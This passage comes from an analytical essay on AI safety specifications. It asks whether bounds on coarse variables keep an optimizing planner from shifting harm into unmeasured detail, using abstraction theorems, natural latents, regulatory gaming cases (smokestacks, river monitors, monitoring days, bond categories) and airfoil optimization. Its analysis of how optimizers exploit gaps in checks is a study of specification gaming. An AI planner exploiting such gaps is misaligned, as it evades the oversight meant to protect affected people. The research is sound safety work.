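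This is a good answer to the worry that coarse-graining makes a proof false, but it assumes that people will respond to a loose bound by holding the policy back. A developer who finds that no useful plan passes under a sound model might instead switch to a model that uses averages, under which many of them would pass. Dalrymple also did not expect existing model-checking methods to scale well, and he thought the hard part was finding a good framework for combining models at different levels of detail. He referred the critic to *Formal Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Space MDPs via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which notes that a guaranteed error bound between a continuous system and a finite model requires a similarity relation between the two.

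### Merging situations that behave almost alike

A less demanding approach allows a small error. If the fine states that share a coarse state behave nearly alike, the detail the model leaves out can't matter much.

If the harm done on any day differs by at most $\epsilon$ between fine states that share a coarse state, then two plans that produce the same coarse states for $n$ days differ in total harm by at most $n\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is a tenth of an illness per day, the plans differ by at most 36.5 illnesses over a year, however strong the search that produced them. The condition fails badly in the water example, because a mean of 10 is compatible with no one drinking harmful water and with 200,000 people drinking it.

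Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, prove a result for a harder problem, in which the coarse model also has to choose the actions. Their decision-maker earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The most it can earn in total is $1/(1-\gamma)$. The value of an action in a state is the total reward from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. Two fine states may share a coarse state only if the value of every action differs by at most $\epsilon$ between them. If the decision-maker then follows the best policy for the coarse model, its loss compared with the best policy for the detailed system is at most

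$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof has three steps. The coarse model's value for each action is off by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Its value may be too high for one action and too low for another, so the action the decision-maker chooses can be worse than the best one by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The decision-maker can make this mistake at every step, so the total discounted loss is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

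The bound applies to the policy that an optimizer would choose, so a perfect search of the coarse model does not break it. But the tolerance has to be small. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the most that anyone can earn is 20:

| Tolerance $\epsilon$ | Largest possible loss | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.08 | 0.4% |
| 0.001 | 0.8 | 4% |
| 0.01 | 8 | 40% |
| 0.025 | 20 | 100% |

At a tolerance of 0.025, the bound no longer rules out losing everything. If decisions matter over a longer period, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound stops ruling this out at a tolerance of 0.005.

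Modellers would usually prefer to compare immediate rewards and the probabilities of what happens next, which are easier to observe. Abel and colleagues have a bound for that comparison too, but it grows with the number of fine states. With 100 fine states and $\gamma = 0.95$, the rewards and probabilities have to match to within about 0.000013 for the bound to rule out a total loss. The bound covers the worst case, and real losses may be much smaller.

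Their experiments show both gradual and sudden losses of value. In a test problem with 100 randomly connected states, raising the tolerance reduced the number of coarse states and gradually lowered the value. In another, where a simulated taxi has to deliver passengers, a tolerance between 0.02 and 0.025 shrank the model without losing value, but the value fell sharply at higher tolerances. Abel and colleagues explain that once the coarse model loses information critical for reaching the goal, the taxi can't earn any reward. Safety could well behave like the taxi problem, since a harmless plan and a disastrous one may differ only in a variable that the coarse model leaves out.

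The theorem also doesn't explain how to tell whether two fine states are similar enough. In the experiments, Abel and colleagues solved the detailed problem first and then merged the states. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which builds on the same work, points out that needing the solution first defeats the purpose of abstraction, and presents approximate criteria to avoid this. Hidden harm is harder still to limit this way because the values in the theorem come from the stated reward. If the reward doesn't depend on lead, two states can have identical values and very different amounts of lead.

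### Conserved totals, mixing and shared causes

So far, modellers have had to make coarse bounds safe, but physical limits often help. The second premise is about passing plans, and a plan can reach only some of the fine states that are compatible with a coarse state. For instance, all the air in a room could in principle gather in one half. Even with only 100 molecules, the chance of finding it that way is about one in $10^{30}$, and no practical plan would bring it about without a pump and a wall.

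Some totals can change only through what enters and leaves. A spinning wheel that stores one kilowatt-hour of energy in its motion can release at most that stored energy, however it breaks apart, so a limit on the stored energy covers every detail of the break-up. If hot fragments set a building on fire, the fire can release far more energy, so the limit has to cover everything that could take part. For a quantity that can't be negative, a limit on its average or total gives a similar guarantee through Markov's inequality, though a weak one for small groups.

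Mixing evens out differences that a planner creates. Suppose a share $s$ of the water in every district comes from a common pool, in which the contaminant is at the regional mean of 10 units. The rest comes from the district's own plant, which delivers at most 60 units, the level of untreated water. The highest concentration that any district can receive is then

$$60(1-s) + 10s = 60 - 50s.$$

If $s$ is more than a fifth, no district reaches the harmful level of 50. If $s$ is a half, no district gets more than 35. The limit on the mean is unchanged, and the planner can still save money by neglecting some treatment plants, but none of the passing plans harms anyone.

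Shared causes have a similar effect. If all 100 districts draw from one reservoir and treat the water the same way, then when the concentration is high in one district, it is nearly always high in the others. The mean is therefore a good guide to the concentration in each district.

### Natural abstractions

The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes that such cases are typical. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that most details of one part of the world have no effect far away, that a small summary captures whatever does, and that many kinds of minds will learn the same summaries. If that is right, familiar coarse variables such as temperature and pressure are likely to be the ones that matter, and an AI system will probably represent them too.

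A recent version gives exact conditions. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider several observed parts of the world and an unobserved variable that summarizes something about them. The variable is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation* means that the parts are independent of one another once we know the variable.
- *Redundancy* means that each part alone is enough to work out the variable.

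Their standard example is a gas that has settled to an even temperature. We can find the temperature from any one chunk of the gas, which gives redundancy. Once we know the temperature, the motion of the molecules in one chunk gives us no information about the motion in a distant one, which gives mediation. A die of unknown bias works the same way, because 500 rolls are enough to estimate the bias, and the next 500 rolls are independent of them given the bias.

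The conditions need only hold approximately. In a worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Someone who sees only the second batch can nearly always tell which side came up more often in the first. Their remaining uncertainty averages about 0.058 bits, compared with one bit for someone who sees neither batch.

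Their main theorem concerns two agents who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different concepts. If one agent's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of any variable the other agent uses to explain how the parts are related. No weaker condition guarantees this. A safety specification about the pressure of a gas would therefore still refer to something in the planner's model, even if the planner had a better theory of gases than its designers.

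The two conditions help test whether a coarse bound also limits harm from fine detail. If mediation holds, the details of a gas can affect distant people only through variables such as temperature, so the harm to them doesn't depend on the omitted details. If redundancy holds, no part of the system can be far from the overall value. The regional mean in the water example fails the redundancy condition if the planner controls each district separately, because the mean can't be inferred from one district's concentration. If all the districts draw from one reservoir, it can be inferred from any tap. Wentworth and Lorell state that natural latents do not always exist, so the theorem doesn't establish how many safety-relevant variables are natural latents.

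### Does the regularity survive optimization?

Critics reply that people observed these regularities in situations that nobody had optimized. Wentworth and Lorell's conditions depend on a probability distribution over what happens, and a planner changes that distribution. If someone chose the second batch of Carol's flips by hand to get a particular result, the first batch would not help predict the second. This kind of failure is the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

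Dalrymple argues that physical phenomena are likely to stay robust even if powerful AI systems change the world dramatically, and that their scientific explanations are compact enough for people to understand. He wants specifications that connect high-level human concepts to those explanations.

Each side is right about some regularities. Conservation of energy and the laws of mixing hold under any plan, but whether a particular system is well mixed depends on its pipes, pumps and valves, which a planner may control. In the water example, pumping water through the common pool costs money, so a planner told to save money might close the connecting pipes, which would reduce $s$ to zero. The link between districts that share a reservoir is even weaker, because a planner can break it by treating their water differently.

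One remedy is to include in the specification the conditions that a regularity depends on. For physics in general, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a specification should require the system to stay within the domain where the theories are known to be accurate. The water utility's specification could similarly require that at least a quarter of every district's water come from the common pool. That adds one variable per district, but it is far easier to check than every detail of the treatment plants. Someone still has to know that the mixing makes the limit on the mean safe.

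### A vessel, a cap on emissions and a cap on chemicals

A pressure limit in a gas vessel is the best case for coarse bounds. A cubic metre of gas at ten atmospheres has about $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ molecules, and the fine state includes the position and speed of each one. Yet random motion changes the pressure in even a cubic millimetre by only about two parts in a billion, and a pressure difference crosses a one-metre vessel of air in about three milliseconds. So a planner can hardly put dangerous pressure on one patch of the wall while the rest stays within the limit. An explosion inside the vessel could do so briefly, so the limit has to apply to the peak pressure at the wall, not an hourly average.

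The planner could still make the vessel burst at a permitted pressure by neglecting to maintain the wall. In a thin-walled cylinder, the stress in the wall is the pressure times the radius divided by the thickness. At ten atmospheres and a radius of half a metre, a wall 10 millimetres thick carries about 50 megapascals. If corrosion thins it to 2 millimetres, the stress is about 250 megapascals, roughly where ordinary structural steel starts to deform permanently. To rule this out, the model would need to assume the thinnest wall that could occur, or the specification would need to require inspections. Knowing the pressure therefore makes nearly all the details of the gas irrelevant, but the condition of the steel still matters.

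How well a cap on total emissions limits harm depends on the pollutant. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a long time and winds spread it around the world, so a tonne from one chimney warms the planet about as much as a tonne from any other. A cap on the total limits this harm no matter which factories emit the gas. But factories that burn fuel also emit soot, which falls mostly nearby.

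Suppose two towns each have a factory that emits 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, with soot in proportion, and a new cap limits the factories' combined emissions to 100 tonnes. If both factories cut their emissions by half, each town gets half as much soot. If cuts are cheaper at the second factory, the cheapest plan may close it and leave the first one unchanged. The climate effect is the same, but the first town gets twice as much soot as under the even plan. Critics have raised this worry about California's carbon market. The first town is no worse off than before the cap, so whether the plan moves harm depends on which baseline we choose.

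A cap on the mass of chemicals that a factory releases, with no regard to their toxicity, offers the least protection. Imagine a factory that releases 200 kilograms a year of chemical A. It could also use a process that releases a much smaller amount of chemical B, which is 1,000 times as toxic per kilogram. The regulator caps releases at 100 kilograms. If we give A a harm of 1 per kilogram, the options are:

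| Plan | Release per year | Meets the cap | Harm | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old process | 200 kg of A | No | 200 | None |
| Capture half of the A | 100 kg of A | Yes | 100 | $1 million |
| Switch process | 20 kg of B | Yes | 20,000 | $300,000 |

A planner that minimizes cost switches to the process that releases B. The factory then releases only a fifth of the permitted mass but does 100 times as much harm as it did before the cap. Nothing in physics prevents this. Every plan conserves mass, and measuring the mass perfectly would not help.

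Since physics alone can't settle which chemicals are toxic, Dalrymple and colleagues say modellers must infer the missing facts from data and make conservative assumptions about what remains unknown. For this factory, a conservative cap on mass would have to treat every kilogram as if it were B. Keeping harm at 100 or below would then require a cap of 0.1 kilograms, which would also rule out the plan to capture half of the A. A cap weighted by toxicity would allow that plan and reject the switch to B, but someone has to measure the toxicity of each chemical first. A planner that can design new chemicals will keep finding ones that nobody has tested, so the weighted cap would have to treat any untested chemical as at least as toxic as the worst one known.

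## Firms and officials under coarse rules

The factory that switches to a more toxic chemical is hypothetical, but companies and officials have faced many real rules that limit only a few measured quantities. Their responses are a useful test of the arguments because companies and officials are capable and often know exactly what a rule measures. Researchers can sometimes also observe the fine state through satellites or surveys that are not used to enforce the rule. The best evidence comes from natural experiments, in which a rule happens to treat similar places or days differently, so that the rule is the most likely cause of any difference between them.

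### Tall smokestacks

In the early 1970s, the EPA began setting national limits on the concentrations of sulphur dioxide and several other pollutants in outdoor air. Readings from monitors on the ground determine whether each area complies. A coal power plant can lower nearby readings by emitting less, or by releasing the same smoke from a taller stack, because winds are generally faster higher up and carry the smoke further away.

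Many utilities built taller stacks. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Air Quality* (2011), the United States had two stacks higher than 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985. At the end of 2010, coal plants were operating 284 stacks at least 500 feet tall, 14 of which were 1,000 feet or taller.

The limits applied to ground-level air around each monitor, not to the places where the rest of the smoke came down. A taller stack does not reduce emissions, and it gives sulphur dioxide more time in the air to turn into fine particles, which harm the lungs. The natural comparison is a plant that meets the same local limit with a scrubber, which removes most of the sulphur dioxide. But a full set of pollution controls for a typical 500-megawatt plant could cost between $107 million and $165 million, according to figures GAO derived from an engineering study. More than half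 of the boilers attached to tall stacks had no scrubber when GAO surveyed them.

Congress responded in 1977 by adding section 123 to the Clean Air Act. The section prevents states from counting a stack's excess height when they set a plant's emission limit, but it doesn't limit how tall the stack can be. Excess height is any height beyond what the plant needs to keep nearby buildings and hills from pulling its smoke down to the ground. If a plant needs 600 feet and builds 800, the state must set the limit as if the stack were 600 feet tall.

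The construction dates fit the idea that the rules drove the heights. Of the 284 stacks, 117 entered service between 1977 and 1985, while EPA was still working out how to apply section 123. A court largely upheld EPA's regulations in 1988, and only 24 stacks entered service in the next 18 years. Another 47 entered service from 2007 to 2010, and most of these replaced older stacks at plants that were adding pollution controls. The timing is weak evidence, though, because the number of tall stacks also depends on how many large coal plants utilities were building, and GAO had no comparison group.

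GAO also couldn't determine how much pollution the stacks had moved. EPA found that emissions from 31 eastern states and the District of Columbia were preventing states downwind from meeting the air standards, but how far smoke travels depends on its temperature, its speed and the weather as well as on the height of the stack. One atmospheric scientist told GAO that smoke from a short stack could rise higher than smoke from a tall one.

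Even if we knew the distances, the effect on total harm would depend on how illness rises with concentration. If the two are proportional, exposing 100 times as many people to one-hundredth of the concentration causes the same number of illnesses. If low concentrations are harmless, spreading the smoke prevents illness. So the case shows that a limit on local concentrations gave plants an incentive to move pollution and that they did so, but not that total harm rose.

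### Factories near river monitors in China

A monitoring station in a river measures only pollution that enters the water upstream of it. In 2003, China's central government set explicit targets for the readings at its stations and began to consider the results when deciding which local leaders to promote. A local leader therefore had a strong reason to control factories just upstream of a station, and much less reason to control those just downstream.

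In *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (2020), He, Wang and Zhang mapped the factories around 161 stations for the years 2000 to 2007, using production data on 17,726 firms and emissions data on 9,797 polluters. They used a spatial regression discontinuity, a method that tests for a sudden jump at the station itself. A factory two kilometres upstream of a station should resemble one two kilometres downstream in most other ways, and before 2003 firms on the two sides did have similar output, employment, capital and productivity.

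Afterwards, polluting factories immediately upstream emitted about 52% to 57% less chemical oxygen demand, a standard measure of organic pollution in water, than those downstream. Their productivity was at least 24% lower, mainly because they had spent money on equipment that cleans wastewater but adds nothing to output. They also ran for about 200 fewer hours a year.

Several findings suggest that the monitoring rule caused the productivity gap. The gap was close to zero from 2000 to 2002 and appeared in 2003. It was limited to factories within about five kilometres upstream of a monitoring station, since pollution from further away mostly disperses before it reaches the station. There was no gap in industries that don't pollute water, or in emissions of air pollutants. Upstream firms also paid higher discharge fees than downstream firms, although they discharged less.

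He and colleagues also tested other explanations. The government had chosen station sites mostly for the river's depth, speed and width, which makes it less likely that it favored places where factories were already clean. The results also held when the researchers predicted station sites from hydrological stations built decades earlier. The researchers then checked whether dirty factories had moved away from the stretch above a station. The number of polluting firms did not jump there during the study period, although some sorting of this kind became evident in later years.

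Officials cleaned up the upstream side of each station, but nothing indicates that they relocated pollution downstream, making that side dirtier than it would have been without the rule. He and colleagues found no significant spillover from upstream to downstream firms, and China's industrial emissions of chemical oxygen demand fell by 27.6% between 2000 and 2007.

The answer is different if the baseline meets the same bound. If officials had controlled factories equally strictly on both sides of the station, its reading would have been just as good and the water downstream much cleaner. By the definition used here, that difference is relocated harm. But equal control would also have cost more. With a fixed cleaning budget, spreading the money over both sides would have worsened the reading and might have broken the bound. So part of the difference is due to pollution control that the rule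 didn't require.

Some evidence also suggests that harm moved from one group to another. He and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Chinese provinces let the counties furthest downstream take on more water-polluting production, so the pollution flowed into neighbouring provinces.

### Air quality on days without monitoring

A rule can also leave some days unmeasured. In the United States, a county that breaks the national limits on particles in the air faces stricter permits for its factories and may lose federal highway money. Measuring the particles by hand costs about $41,000 a year per site if done daily and $21,000 if done every sixth day. Many sites therefore measure every sixth day, and the EPA publishes the calendar in advance.

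Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to measure haze over 1,193 of these sites on every day of the six-day cycle. Measured particle pollution was 1.6% higher on days without monitoring, which is about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so very little besides the monitoring schedule could explain a regular drop on one day in six.

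Zou found no gap at sites that measured the air daily, where nobody had a reason to create one. There was also no gap at more than 800 sites that measured hazardous pollutants, mostly on the same calendar, because those pollutants weren't subject to a standard. When 490 of the six-day monitors closed, the gap around them disappeared. The satellite measures the whole column of air once a day, at about 10:30 in the morning, so it doesn't directly show what people at ground level were breathing.

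On average the effect is small, and would put the recorded average about 1.3% below the true one if concentrations near the ground followed the same pattern. But the gap exceeded 7% when the county's fine-particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and it vanished when the level was far below the limit. A 7% gap throughout the assessment period would make the recorded average nearly 6% too low, so a county with a true average of 15.8 could pass.

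Local governments seem to have taken part. Many cities issue warnings on days when they expect bad air, asking residents to drive less and use less energy. Zou examined 6,232 warnings and found that a city was about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitoring day. The difference amounts to only about 100 warnings, but it is direct evidence that officials timed a public measure to the monitoring schedule.

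As in China, the untracked pollution did not get worse. When a monitor closed, pollution rose on former monitoring days and barely changed on other days, compared with similar sites in the same state. So people had been cutting pollution on monitoring days without shifting it to other days. Residents were slightly better off than if nobody had responded to the monitoring schedule. They were worse off than under equal daily cuts that reached the same recorded average, which would also have made the five unmonitored days in every six cleaner.

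Officials can also affect the readings more directly. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors tended to be off on days when the local government had issued alerts forecasting bad air. They began with a Jersey City monitor that officials were suspected of shutting down during a 2013 traffic jam, and found that it took 33% fewer samples on alert days. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the United States, their test flagged clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. Turning monitors off on bad days is closer to sensor tampering than to relocation, because it makes the recorded average wrong even for the period that average is meant to cover.

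### Riskier bonds in the same category

Financial rules often sort risks into categories and treat everything in a category alike. US insurance companies must hold capital against the bonds they own, so that they can still pay claims if some borrowers default. Each bond's credit rating places it in one of six categories, which determines how much capital it requires. The requirement per $100 is 30 cents for bonds rated AAA, AA or A, 96 cents for bonds rated BBB, and $16.96 for bonds rated CCC, which are much more likely to default.

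Bonds in the same category are not equally risky. Investors demand a higher yield from a borrower they consider more likely to default, and their opinion often changes before the rating does. An insurer that wants income can therefore buy the bonds with the highest yields in a category without having to hold more capital.

*Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market* (Becker and Ivashina, 2012) compares insurers with mutual funds and pension funds, which don't face these capital rules, using quarterly records of bond holdings from 2004 to 2010. Across categories, insurers strongly preferred the safer bonds, as the rule is meant to encourage. Within the two safest categories, however, they preferred the riskier bonds, which have higher yields. Insurers held 63% of the three groups' combined holdings in the lowest-yielding quarter of these bonds and 86% in the highest-yielding quarter.

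Bonds in the same category can differ in risk. Becker and Ivashina ranked bonds in the safest category by the price of insuring them against default. The quarter of bonds that were cheapest to insure had a 1% chance of falling into a worse category over the next three months, compared with 6% for the most expensive quarter.

Skill at finding bargains does not seem to explain the high yields, because the bonds that insurers preferred performed no better than others, fluctuated more and moved more closely with the market as a whole. The pattern also persisted when Becker and Ivashina controlled for other features that insurers might care about and that tend to go with high yields, such as how long a bond lasts or how easy it is to sell. It disappeared in the second half of 2007, as the financial crisis began, and returned in the second half of 2009. Their published article, Becker and Ivashina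 (2015), reports the same tendency, again strongest in economic expansions.

Insurers that had bought more high-yield bonds lost more of their stock market value in the crisis. Policyholders and the public schemes that guarantee their policies were also exposed to the extra risk, though these losses alone don't show that any policyholder went unpaid.

Insurers later did the same with collateralized loan obligations, which pool company loans and sell claims on the pool in layers. The top layers get paid first and have the highest ratings. In *Insurance companies and the growth of corporate loans' securitization*, Fringuellotti and Santos (2022) found that insurers' holdings grew almost ninefold after the crisis, to $125 billion in 2019. Insurers strongly preferred middle layers that still had good ratings over the AAA layers, and among investments with the same capital charge, they put more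 money into those with higher yields.

### A limit on the chance of a loss

Banks and funds often limit *value at risk*, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with some small probability, such as 5%. The limit does not restrict how large the losses can be in those 5% of cases. In the theoretical model of *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001), an investor who maximizes expected utility under such a limit often takes more risk than one without it, and so loses more when losses occur.

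For example, a manager might have $100 to invest for a year, with a 60% chance of a good year, a 36% chance of a poor year and a 4% chance of a crash. The manager can buy contracts that each pay $1 in one of these cases and nothing otherwise. Contracts for a good year and for a poor year cost 45 cents each, and contracts for a crash cost 10 cents each.

The crash contract costs 2.5 cents for each percentage point of probability, compared with 1.25 cents for the poor year and 0.75 cents for the good year. Prices in real markets tend to follow this pattern because people most want extra money when nearly everyone is losing it.

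Suppose the manager maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, a standard way to model caution. Without any limit, the best plan is to divide the money among the cases in proportion to their probabilities, with $60 spent on a good year, $36 on a poor one and $4 on a crash. The manager ends up with $133.30 in a good year, $80 in a poor one and $40 in a crash.

Now add a rule that the chance of losing money may not exceed 5%.

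1. The poor year has a 36% chance, so the manager must avoid a loss there. That requires 100 contracts, which cost $45, or $9 more than before.
2. The crash has only a 4% chance, so the rule permits any loss in a crash, however large.
3. The extra $9 has to come from somewhere. The best plan takes it from the good year and the crash in proportion to what the manager was spending on each, so spending on the crash falls from $4 to about $3.44.
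4. The manager now has only $34.40 left after a crash. The loss there has grown from $60 to $65.60.

Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected loss instead, which takes account of both the chance of a loss and its size. In the example, the plan that meets the 5% rule has an expected loss of about $2.60. If the rule limits the expected loss to $2, the manager protects the poor year fully and also buys more crash contracts:

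| Rule | Good year (60%) | Poor year (36%) | Crash (4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $133.30 | $80 | $40 |
| At most a 5% chance of a loss | $114.60 | $100 | $34.40 |
| Expected loss of at most $2 | $111.10 | $100 | $50 |

The plan in the last row would also pass the 5% rule, so it is a fair baseline. The plan that the rule produces loses $15.60 more than this baseline in a crash. The extra loss is a side effect of the manager leaving out crash protection, which is the most expensive kind and which the rule doesn't require.

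The result depends on assumptions about markets. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) added sudden price jumps to a similar model and found that these jumps push the investor towards protecting a minimum level of wealth, which reduces the problem. The effects on the wider market are also unclear. In Basak and Shapiro's model, investors who follow such limits make a falling stock market more volatile. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg built on the same model in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices* and found that these investors tend to reduce market volatility, as regulators intend, but have undesirable effects in some cases.

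### Emissions trading

One would most expect harm to move between places under emissions trading. In 1990, Congress created the Acid Rain Program, which aimed to cut annual sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. The program capped total emissions from power plants and let the plants trade permits. A plant where cutting emissions was expensive could buy permits from one where it was cheap. The cap applied regardless of where the plants were, so people feared that pollution would concentrate around the plants that bought permits.

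Whether trading increases total harm depends on which plants buy. Suppose two plants each emit 100 tons, and a ton from the first plant, which is near a city, does three times as much harm as a ton from the second. Total harm is 400 units. A new cap halves total emissions to 100 tons:

| Who cuts | Emissions near the city | Emissions elsewhere | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both plants equally | 50 | 50 | 200 |
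| Only the plant near the city | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the other plant | 100 | 0 | 300 |

The cap allows anything from 100 to 300 units. Trading makes the outcome worse than equal cuts if cuts are more expensive near cities, and better if they are cheaper there. Here too, the direction depends on the correlation between savings and hidden harm across passing plans. All three outcomes are better than 400. A cap that cuts the total this deeply can leave some places without any benefit, but it can't as easily make them worse off.

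The sulphur dioxide market has an encouraging record overall. According to GAO, measured levels of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ozone and particles all fell between 1990 and 2008. Generating capacity fitted with scrubbers rose from about 87,000 megawatts in 1997 to about 140,000 in 2008, and regulators and utility officials cited the Acid Rain Program as one reason. Many utilities therefore reduced their emissions at the source, whereas tall stacks had only sent the smoke further away.

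These totals can't rule out that trading left some towns with more pollution than equal cuts would have. Checking this would require estimating what each plant would have emitted without trading, then tracing where the smoke went and who breathed it. The same test applies to the worry about soot under California's carbon market.

Ground-level air standards and emission limits for individual plants stayed in force alongside trading, so a plant could not make up for a local violation by buying allowances. Section 123 kept it from meeting the local limit with extra stack height. Plants also did not benefit from missing data. In an interview with Resources, an environmental policy magazine, Zou explained that if a plant in the programme reports too little data, EPA fills the gaps with the highest values from the preceding days. Compliance with the data requirements is very high.

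The Clean Air Interstate Rule of 2005, a later trading scheme, relied on a regional total. It let states meet their targets for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides through regional trading. In 2008, a court found significant flaws in EPA's approach and sent the rule back to the agency. EPA's proposed replacement identified how much each state contributed to violations in downwind states, a finer variable than the regional total.

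### What separates the cases

In some of these cases people made the untracked part worse, and in others they only left it alone. The difference shows up when we change the baseline:

| Case | Untracked part compared with no rule | Untracked part compared with an even or more careful way of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Smokestacks | More pollution downwind | More pollution downwind |
| River stations | No clear change | More pollution downstream |
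| Monitoring days | No clear change | Dirtier air on the other days |
| Bond categories | Unclear, since insurers still preferred safer categories | Riskier bonds |
| Limit on the chance of a loss (model) | Larger loss in a crash | Larger loss in a crash |

The right-hand column fits the definition of relocation, and all five cases have an excess there. But a regulator deciding whether to have the rule at all should look at the middle column, where the evidence of damage is much thinner. We also can't infer from these cases how common the problem is, because researchers tend to study rules that they suspect people of gaming. The test of 1,300 air monitors is a partial exception, since it covered monitors where nobody had alleged gaming, and it flagged clusters in only 14 metropolitan areas.

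People exploited the gap mainly when the rule put pressure on them. Air pollution dipped on monitoring days in counties near the limit but not in those far below it. Insurers with less capital to spare bought more of the high-yield bonds. In China, the productivity gap at the river stations was large where the city's party secretary was young enough for promotion and small elsewhere. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, examines contracts between Chinese cities and the companies that run their air monitors, and finds that a reform affected these contracts only where leaders were still eligible for promotion. In terms of the earlier argument, an optimizer that can meet a bound without giving anything up has no reason to look for easier ways to meet it.

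The trade-off premise implies that exploiting the gap must also be cheap. Zou found that counties with many wood product manufacturers were especially likely to have large pollution gaps between monitored and unmonitored days. These factories use only about 60% of their capacity, so they can easily shift work between days. Being near a power plant did not similarly predict large gaps. Coal plants emit far more particles, but they often run around the clock, and slowing them down one day in six would be very expensive.

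Knowing the rule mattered more in some of these cases than in others. Factories can't time their emissions to a monitoring calendar they haven't seen, and an official can't favour the downstream side without knowing where the station is. Zou suspects that local governments did much of the coordinating, partly because they see recent readings that factories usually don't. But an insurer doesn't need to understand the rule's weaknesses, because anyone who looks for the highest yield at a given capital charge ends up with the riskier bonds. Similarly, the manager in the loss example neglects the crash just by spending money where it does the most good. The same would be true of a planner that minimizes cost, so we shouldn't expect its ignorance of the specification to protect us.

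Finer measurement usually narrowed the gap. At sites that measured the air every third day, it was less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero, although Zou found signs that gaming still occurred at some of them. Making a coarse measurement more trustworthy, without making it finer, can widen such a gap. Some Chinese river stations relied on technicians, whose results local officials could influence, and others reported automatically to the central government. The productivity gap between upstream and downstream factories was significantly larger around the automatic stations. Officials there couldn't easily change the numbers, so they had to clean the water that the station measured, but they still had no reason to clean the rest.

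## Design software and learned planners that exploit a simplified simulation

Engineering software changes a design, scores the result with a simulation and keeps the changes that improve the score. Unlike the officials, utilities and insurers who used gaps in their rules, it has nothing to gain, and it has no information about why anyone wants the design. If losses still end up in whatever the simulation leaves out, search alone is enough to put them there.

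### Wings with bumps

Mark Drela of MIT designed the aerofoil, or wing cross-section, of the human-powered aircraft Daedalus in 1987. In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization* (1998), he tried to improve it by using an optimization program to minimize drag. Drag depends on the lift coefficient, a measure of how much lift the wing produces for its size and speed, and Drela expected the wing to operate at lift coefficients from 1.0 to 1.5.

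The program described each new shape as the old one plus a sum of sine waves along the surface. The heights of the waves were the design variables, so more variables allowed finer detail. At each step, a flow simulation computed the drag and its sensitivity to each variable, and the program changed the shape to lower the drag.

With only the lift fixed, the program soon produced a wing too thin to build. Drela then fixed the thickness at two places, the angles of the leading and trailing edges, and the pitching moment, which is the force that twists the wing. He added the limit on pitching moment after finding that the program kept increasing the twist. More twist requires a heavier structure, and drag alone doesn't reflect weight.

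Drela first minimized drag at a single lift coefficient, 1.25. He reports that with 40 free variables the drag there fell by 13%, though the drag values he prints imply about 16%. When he computed the drag at other lift coefficients, he found that each increase in the number of variables had narrowed the range over which the new aerofoil was better, almost to nothing with 40. He concluded that, in practice, the aerofoils got considerably worse as he added variables.

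The cause was a small bump that the program added to the wing. On a slow wing, the smooth flow near the surface can lift off, turn turbulent and reattach further back, enclosing a bubble of nearly stagnant air. Mixing in this bubble causes drag. The bump filled the bubble, but the bubble moves when the lift changes. At lower lift, the air separated from the bump and formed a larger bubble than before. At higher lift, the turbulence started much further forward, friction rose quickly and the wing soon stalled.

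Drela responded by including more lift coefficients in the score:

| Lift coefficients in the score | Variables needed to get close to the optimum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 40 | One bump, and a gain only very close to 1.25 |
| 1.0 and 1.5 | 60 | Two bumps, still worse than the original in practice |
| Six values from 0.8 to 1.6 | 90 | Six bumps, much smaller losses in between, and a slight gain at lower lift |

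Drela wrote of the "almost devious cleverness" of an optimizer with many design variables, and he thought no aerodynamicist could have foreseen the six bumps. The program only lowered a weighted average of the drag at six conditions, and the simulation was right about the drag at each of them. The mistake was in the problem Drela had set, which left out the conditions in between.

A rough count shows why extra variables make this worse. For small changes of shape, drag at one lift coefficient is a linear function of the 40 variables, so there are 39 independent ways to change the shape without affecting that drag to first order. Any of them may change the drag under other conditions. Each additional lift coefficient in the score removes at most one. Drela therefore proposed increasing the number of sampled conditions in proportion to the number of design variables. Because each added condition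 requires more computation, he advised engineers to use as few variables as possible, but warned that too few could rule out much better designs.

His other example is closer to a safety specification because it involves a bound. He optimized an aerofoil at Mach 0.74, a typical jet speed, and required it to keep its original thickness at a point 35% of the way back from the leading edge. The drag fell by 40% and the bound held, but the wing became considerably thinner on average over the region where a jet has its main structural box. If the baseline is the original aerofoil, which meets the same bound, this is relocation in the sense used here, with lost strength standing in for harm.

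Drela replaced the bound with a limit on the average bending strain across the whole box. The box kept a reasonable thickness, and the drag still fell by 37%. But the program hollowed out the underside of the wing in front of the box, which might be impractical to build, and the drag increased considerably at lower speeds. Scoring the wing at four speeds gave what Drela called an attractive improvement on the original, apart from the hollow and a thin trailing edge. The bumps remained but were much milder.

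### Checkerboards in structural layouts

Drela's simulation was accurate wherever the program used it. In structural design, optimizers also find layouts that the simulation scores wrongly.

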